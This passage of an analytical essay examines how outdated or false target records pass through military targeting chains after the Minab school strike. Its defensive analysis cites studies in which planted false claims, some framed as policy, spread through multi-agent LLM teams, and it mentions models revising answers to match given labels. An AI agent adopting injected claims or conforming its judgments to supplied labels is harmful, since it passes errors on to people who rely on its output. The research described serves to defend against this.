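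In this hypothetical example, an army holds 1,000 target records, 20 of which describe the wrong building. If it checks each record on entry, while the informant's report and the original picture are available, it catches 75 percent of the wrong ones. If it instead checks the finished target packages, which lack most of the details that would reveal an error, it catches 10 percent. Either check also mistakenly flags 5 percent of the 980 correct records.

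| | Entry check | Final check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong records caught | 15 | 2 |
| Wrong records left | 5 | 18 |
| Sound records delayed | 49 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 23% | 4% |

If each flag takes two hours to resolve, the 64 flags from the entry check would take 128 hours. An army that used both checks would have 4.5 wrong records left on average, if the final check did as well on the errors the entry check missed. It might do worse, since those are probably the harder cases.

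The check at the start works better than the one at the end because of what each checker can see and do. In Singh and Pawar's financial chain, checks at every hand-off removed most of the false figures, while a check at the end removed hardly any because nobody could correct the text afterward. A final reviewer who opened the original files and could send a package back might do nearly as well as the clerk at the start.

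Armies could measure where a check is most useful. *Sherlock* (2025) describes a system that plants faults at different steps of a chain of language-model agents and records how much each fault changes the final output. It then checks the steps where faults do the most damage, because checking only the last step misses early errors and checking every step takes too many resources. An army could plant false records in the same way during an exercise and count how many reach the approver.

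### When the reference is wrong

A check compares a record with something else, such as a newer picture or another database, and that reference may be wrong too.

Suppose the reference was copied from the same old files as 12 of the 20 wrong records. Those 12 match the reference, so the check misses them. It still catches 75 percent of the other eight, but that leaves 14 wrong records instead of five, and the 12 that matched are now marked as verified.

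*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a general condition for imperfect checks. If a check accepts a wrong result with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability r, then:

odds of error after acceptance = odds of error before × a/(1 − r)

The check therefore helps only if it accepts wrong records less often than correct ones. In the original comparison, it accepts 25 percent of wrong records (a = 0.25) and rejects 5 percent of correct ones (r = 0.05), so the odds that a record is wrong fall from 20:980 to 5:931. But if nearly all the wrong records were copies of the reference, the check might accept 99 percent of them. It would still reject 5 percent of the correct records, perhaps those that had been recently updated. The ratio of the two acceptance rates would then be 0.99/0.95, slightly above 1, and the accepted records would contain a higher share of errors than the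 original thousand.

The worst result comes from automatic correction. If the 49 false flags arose because the reference was out of date, software that replaced every flagged record with the reference's version would correct 15 records and make 49 others wrong, raising the army's total of wrong records from 20 to 54. A mismatch is a good reason to look at the building again, but it isn't enough to tell which of the two descriptions is false.

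### The age and source of a record

The simplest entry check is to refuse any record that lacks a source or the date someone last observed the place. A clerk or a program can do this in seconds. It catches anonymous claims and old reports that someone has recently copied, but not an informant's recent, well-documented lie.

It would also have accepted the Minab record, which was apparently true when somebody created it. To catch buildings that change later, the army has to give each record an expiry date. If 2 percent of buildings change use each year and every recheck finds the change, 1,000 records rechecked every ten years contain about 95 errors at any time. A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst described a cycle of three to five years as the rule. A three-year cycle would reduce the errors to about 30 but require 333 rechecks a year instead of 100.

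The US military may struggle to do that much checking. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes a target database called MIDB that dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the newspaper that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

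### Doubtful merges and track links

When software joins two people's records or two sightings of a truck, it can send the uncertain cases to a person. If it makes 10,000 merges and a clerk spends ten minutes on each of the 500 least certain, the review takes about 83 hours. The clerk will catch errors like the phone registration that matched about 50 people equally well, as long as the software has kept the other candidates.

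The clerk never sees a false match that gets a high score. The two men named Khalid Mehmood scored 0.98, so a review limited to scores between 0.4 and 0.8 would have skipped them. Checking a random sample of the high-scoring merges would show how common such cases are, though it would catch few of them.

The software can calculate how close a tracking decision was. At the bridge, the total squared miss was 50 for the correct pairing of the two trucks and 2 for the swapped one. If the tracker's predictions are typically off by 10 metres and the errors follow a bell curve, the swap is only e^((50 − 2)/200), or about 1.27, times as probable as the correct pairing, which is 56 percent against 44. A rule to review every link below 90 percent would catch this one, and the software could remove the "rocket crew" label from both trucks until somebody identified them again.

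The drawback is that the real rocket crew may escape in the meantime. The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of the tracker's error. If that estimate were wrongly set at a metre, the tracker would treat the swap as certain. The rule would not have helped in Kabul in 2021, where the analysts tracked the car correctly but had misidentified the compound it came from.

### Carrying the source and the doubt along

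If every hand-off includes the original source, its date and any doubts, an approver reading about Canal Street sees "one informant, June 2017, may be a grain store". The later checks need this information, though including it doesn't catch errors by itself. It also makes messages longer, and an approver may skip the extra lines.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, turned the idea into a working system for language-model agents. They began with a model of how one false claim spreads:

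s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β × s_j(t))]

s_i(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the false claim in round t, and δ is the chance that it drops the claim before the next round. β is the chance that one message containing the claim persuades its reader. ∏ multiplies over all the agents j whose messages agent i reads, so the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them persuades it.

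The researchers estimated β at 0.37 for agents that broadcast to one another. This means an agent adopts the false claim 37 percent of the time when one other agent holds it, 60 percent when two do and 75 percent when three do. The formula counts each of those other agents as a separate influence, even if all three are repeating the same message.

Xie and colleagues derive a warning sign from this, which they call a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor of risk. A false claim tends to grow at first if β × ρ(A) is greater than δ, where ρ(A) measures how strongly messages feed back through the network. In a strict one-way line of agents, nothing feeds back and ρ(A) is zero, so the warning never appears, even when every agent passes the error to the next. A targeting chain runs mostly one way, so the formula for each step is more useful there than the warning sign.

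Researchers tested how an error spreads through teams of agents built with six widely used frameworks. They gave the first agent an outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, including in teams with a reviewer. The spread depended heavily on where the error entered. In one framework, LangGraph, an error planted in the coordinating agent infected the whole system, while one planted in an ordinary worker reached an infection rate of only 9.7 percent.

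The proposed remedy is a program that sits between the agents. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a lineage graph, a record of where earlier claims came from and which ones the program has confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from confirmed ones, and it blocks contradicted claims and returns them to the sender with the conflicting evidence. It treats all other claims as uncertain, and the operator chooses how many of them to verify with a knowledge base and a second language model.

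| Uncertain claims verified | Runs with no planted error in the final product | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but marked as uncertain | 89% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Those from influential agents | 93% | 30,844 | 180 |
| All | 94% | 57,610 | 218 |

Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and their number largely determines the cost. Verifying everything used 2.7 times as many tokens as verifying nothing and added only five percentage points. Most of the benefit came from blocking contradictions and keeping unverified claims out of the confirmed record. In a separate test with no defence, only 2.2 percent of runs stayed free of the error.

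Some results were weaker than the averages. In LangGraph, when the attacker presented the false claim as company policy, the setting that used the fewest resources protected only 58 percent of runs. Without protection, a plain false claim still seldom reached the final product, but one presented as policy or as an urgent security fix usually did. An old entry in a target database is probably closer to the second kind, because it arrives with official authority. The researchers planted all the errors, so the results don't measure how often agents make such errors themselves.

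The remedy also depends on the accuracy of the confirmed claims it checks new reports against. If the program has already wrongly confirmed that 12 Canal Street is a rocket store, it will block a true report that the building holds grain, because that report contradicts a confirmed claim.

### Identifying the target again without the label

An analyst who receives a picture marked "naval facility" is likely to look for signs of a naval facility. The army can instead give a second analyst only the coordinates and a recent picture and ask what the building is. A program compares the answer with the label after the analyst has recorded it. An outdoor play area had been visible at Minab since 2017, so "school" would have been a natural answer there.

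The file name, the colour of the dot on the map and the target's place in a priority list can all reveal a hidden label. If the queue contains only proposed targets, the analyst also knows that somebody suspects every building in it. The army could mix in ordinary buildings, including known schools and clinics. This would increase the work but also show how often analysts miss a school.

This check catches outdated descriptions and wrong coordinates when the error is visible from above. It won't catch a clinic that still looks like the barracks it used to be, or two men's records that were wrongly merged, unless the second analyst also works from the original records. It also fails if both analysts use the same seven-year-old picture.

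Identifying every target a second time would take few analysts compared with Maven's more than 100,000 users. According to Harper, Cameron Stanley said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. At half an hour per target, identifying them all again would take 171 hours a day, the work of about 22 analysts on eight-hour shifts. If analysts also had to identify one ordinary building for every target, the work would take about 43 analysts.

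A language model could do some of this work if it received only the raw material. A separate program should store the model's first answer before the model sees the label, so that it can't change that answer to match, as models did with wrong drafts in Gong and colleagues' tests. People may also misuse the result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares West Point cadets with the general public, covers two opposite risks of decision-support systems, automation bias (trusting a program too much) and algorithm aversion (rejecting its advice because it comes from a program). If analysts disagree with the software's label, somebody has to examine the evidence instead of siding with whichever they usually trust.

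### Asking what would disprove the claim

Before approving a strike, an officer could be required to write down what observers would expect to see if the identification were wrong, and who has looked for it. If the Canal Street building were a grain store, for example, they might see grain lorries, no guards and people going in to sleep. If nobody has watched the entrance for a morning, the officer knows which observation is missing.

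The question is easy to ask, and it helps counter the kind of reasoning seen in Kabul, where analysts took ordinary errands as signs of a plot. The officer has to write down the answer before new footage arrives, because afterwards anyone can easily find a reason why a scene fits. In the Belgrade case, asking it would have led staff to consider whether their databases would show an embassy if one stood there. They could have tested this by looking up a few embassies whose current addresses they knew.

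Asking what else the evidence could show fails when nobody thinks of the right alternative, or when the target package omits the details that would suggest one. The question may also become a formality. An officer with 300 packages could paste the same answer into all of them, so a useful form would require the reviewer's name and the date of the review. New observations are much harder to get than an answer to this question, because drones and analysts' time are scarce.

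### The last look and the recall

A last look shortly before weapon release can catch changes since the earlier checks, such as a family moving into an empty barracks, and can reveal people nearby. It is weak against misidentification, because a picture of a man getting into a car doesn't show whether two files linked to him are about the same person.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) notes that US forces had improved their procedures in recent years. These included using several intelligence sources, having teams advise on the civilian surroundings, and confirming that a target was lawful before approving it. But according to The Decoder, "target vetting", which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, is an optional step that a commander can request under US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the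 Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether anyone requested it before the Minab strike.

Recalling an order can work against any kind of first error, provided somebody discovers the error in time. It requires records of which orders depend on which entry, and crews who acknowledge the recall message. The recall usually has to arrive before the weapon is released, although operators can redirect some missiles in flight. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes checks before or during a software agent's task, which can stop an action, from checks afterwards, which are useful for auditing and learning but can't prevent the harm. A damage assessment comes after the harm, though it may still protect the next building with the same fault in its record.

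### Using AI to find outdated records

Computers are well suited to searching thousands of old records for signs of change. In the process Albergotti's sources described, software compares old and new pictures only after a human reviewer notices something odd. An army could reverse the order by having software compare pictures of every target and people examine the changes it finds.

Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could also check targets against public services such as Google Maps and flag conflicts for human review. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so this kind of search might have exposed the error. Public maps contain mistakes, and an enemy could add a false school to one, so a conflict should prompt another review of the site.

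Palantir has promoted tools for this purpose. According to *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the company's engineers demonstrated a "Collateral Concern Check Framework" in June 2025, eight months before the Minab strike. The software searches for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian sites near a proposed target. It always checks the global no-strike list, and the customer decides which other lists to add, how far to search and how often.

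A second Palantir product, Target Workbench, has optional AI that scans less structured material, such as photographs, social media posts and aid workers' reports, for signs of civilians. A user confirms or rejects each finding, and later searches can include the result. The company's engineers presented this partly as a response to how old the no-strike list is.

These are a vendor's claims about its own products. The engineers gave no figures in the article for how many civilian sites the software finds, how many it misses or how many false alarms it raises. The check also depends on the quality of the lists it searches. If none of them contained the Minab school, a search around its coordinates would have found nothing, as in Belgrade. Shabibi's analysis of Somalia found no evidence that early use of Maven reduced civilian harm.

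### Changes at Central Command after Minab

In June 2026, Admiral Cooper sent his commanders a memo on the duty to protect civilians. When Breaking Defense asked what had prompted it, a spokesman called it a "general reminder to the force" (*In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians*, 2026). A reminder may make officers more careful, but it doesn't show them which of their records are ten years old.

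The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a news item of 22 September, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. According to the item, the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. The item also says the military has added more public sources and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

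The item's description seems to rest on Bloomberg's reporting alone. It cites Bloomberg for Cooper's testimony about the attack and for the state of the databases, but doesn't name a source for the list of changes. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published test results. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the new Maven would have flagged the school.

The item reports that Maven can't correct outdated information in the military's authoritative databases. The people planning strikes use Maven, so they are more likely to see a flag there than the analyst's 2019 note about the school. But if they dismiss the flag, or remove one target without anyone changing the source entry, the false description stays in the database and may enter the next plan. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence could lead to deadly mistakes.

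### Delay

Checks take time, and people can also die because of the delay. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that US forces passed up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because of restrictive rules. He asked how many people had died as a result. He also said that planners fighting Islamic State in 2015 could wait more than 45 days to get a target approved. He expects that a war with China would involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, and thinks tools built for counterinsurgency would be of little use.

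His objection is strongest for targets that are about to move or fire. For fixed buildings, an army can do most of the checking before a war starts, when a two-day delay does almost no harm. In the invented comparison, the entry check prevents 15 wrong strikes and delays 49 sound ones, so it is worthwhile unless the average delay does more than about 31 percent (15/49) as much harm as a wrong strike. Delaying an attack on a launcher might do that much harm, but delaying one on a warehouse rarely would.

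Sometimes waiting also brings a better option. In 2010, Houston Cantwell, then an F-16 pilot, and his wingman decided not to bomb buildings from which fighters were shooting at a US convoy in an Afghan town. The fire did not seem to be hitting anyone, and an AC-130 gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the positions. If the convoy had been losing people, many more could have died during those 15 minutes.

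### False alarms

People stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. About one in four of the entry check's flags is a real error, compared with one in 25 of the final check's. If staff dismissed half the entry check's flags unread, that check would catch 7.5 errors instead of 15.

More specific warnings help. "This intelligence is old" might apply to most of a target list, but an analyst can check a warning like "a play area has appeared since the last review" in a minute. An army could also make old records lose their approved status automatically until somebody confirms them. This wouldn't depend on anyone noticing a warning, but planners under pressure might renew records in bulk without looking at them.

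### Shared mistakes

A second model may miss the same errors as the first. If the entry check left five wrong records, a second check that caught 75 percent of them would leave about one, but a second check that missed the same errors as the first would leave all five. A new source, such as a business listing, a phone call to someone who knows the town or a picture taken this week, is therefore usually better than another model.

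### Warnings without the power to stop a strike

Xie and colleagues tested what happened when their system detected false claims but could no longer block them or send them back. Only 3.1 percent of runs stayed free of the error, compared with 2.2 percent with no defence. The detection still used nearly five times as many tokens as an undefended run. At Minab, according to CNN's sources, commanders received warnings about old intelligence and approved the strikes anyway.

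In *VReAct* (2026), a design for language-model agents, a controller outside the agent enforces the result of each check, so the agent can't proceed past a rejection. The equivalent in a targeting chain would be software that blocks an order while a serious flag is open. Commanders would need a way to override the block in an emergency, because the flag may be wrong and troops may be under fire. The system could require a second officer to agree to the override, and record both officers' names and the reason.

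A binding check gives more power to whoever maintains the reference, so the check should hold a package until somebody has looked at the conflict, without deleting either claim. If officers override the check every day, it has become a warning again, so somebody outside the command should count the overrides.

### The IAPS proposals

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose rules for the software itself. They argue that decision support systems shape a decision before a human is involved, and that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover them. They want the Pentagon to buy only systems that reliably follow their operators' intent and resist manipulation. Suppliers might also have to provide readable and faithful records of a model's reasoning and declare where they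 can't explain its behaviour.

The memo also recommends more testing, including realistic simulations under time pressure, and training commanders on how the software fails. A named person would be accountable for each attack that involves AI-generated targets, and operators would carefully review each of those targets at every stage. Investigators could use logs to reconstruct what happened, which the US military apparently couldn't do for the 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

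Most of the technical failures in the memo concern models that an enemy has tampered with or that pursue the wrong goal. The memo also mentions outdated data, but its proposals address it less directly. A review at every stage adds little if every reviewer reads the same entry. A faithful record of reasoning would usefully show that a model relied on a 2017 report, but not that the warehouse now holds grain. A reviewer also has to compare the reasons with the result, since the two can conflict, as they did in Huyut's sanctions test.

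The memo doesn't set numerical standards for reliability. A buyer could add them by planting a few hundred outdated or wrongly merged records in a test database and running the whole chain, with the human approvers working at wartime speed, so that the test covers the people and procedures as well as the model. The supplier would then have to report how many false records reached an order, how many sound targets the checks delayed, and how long a corrected entry took to reach the crews.
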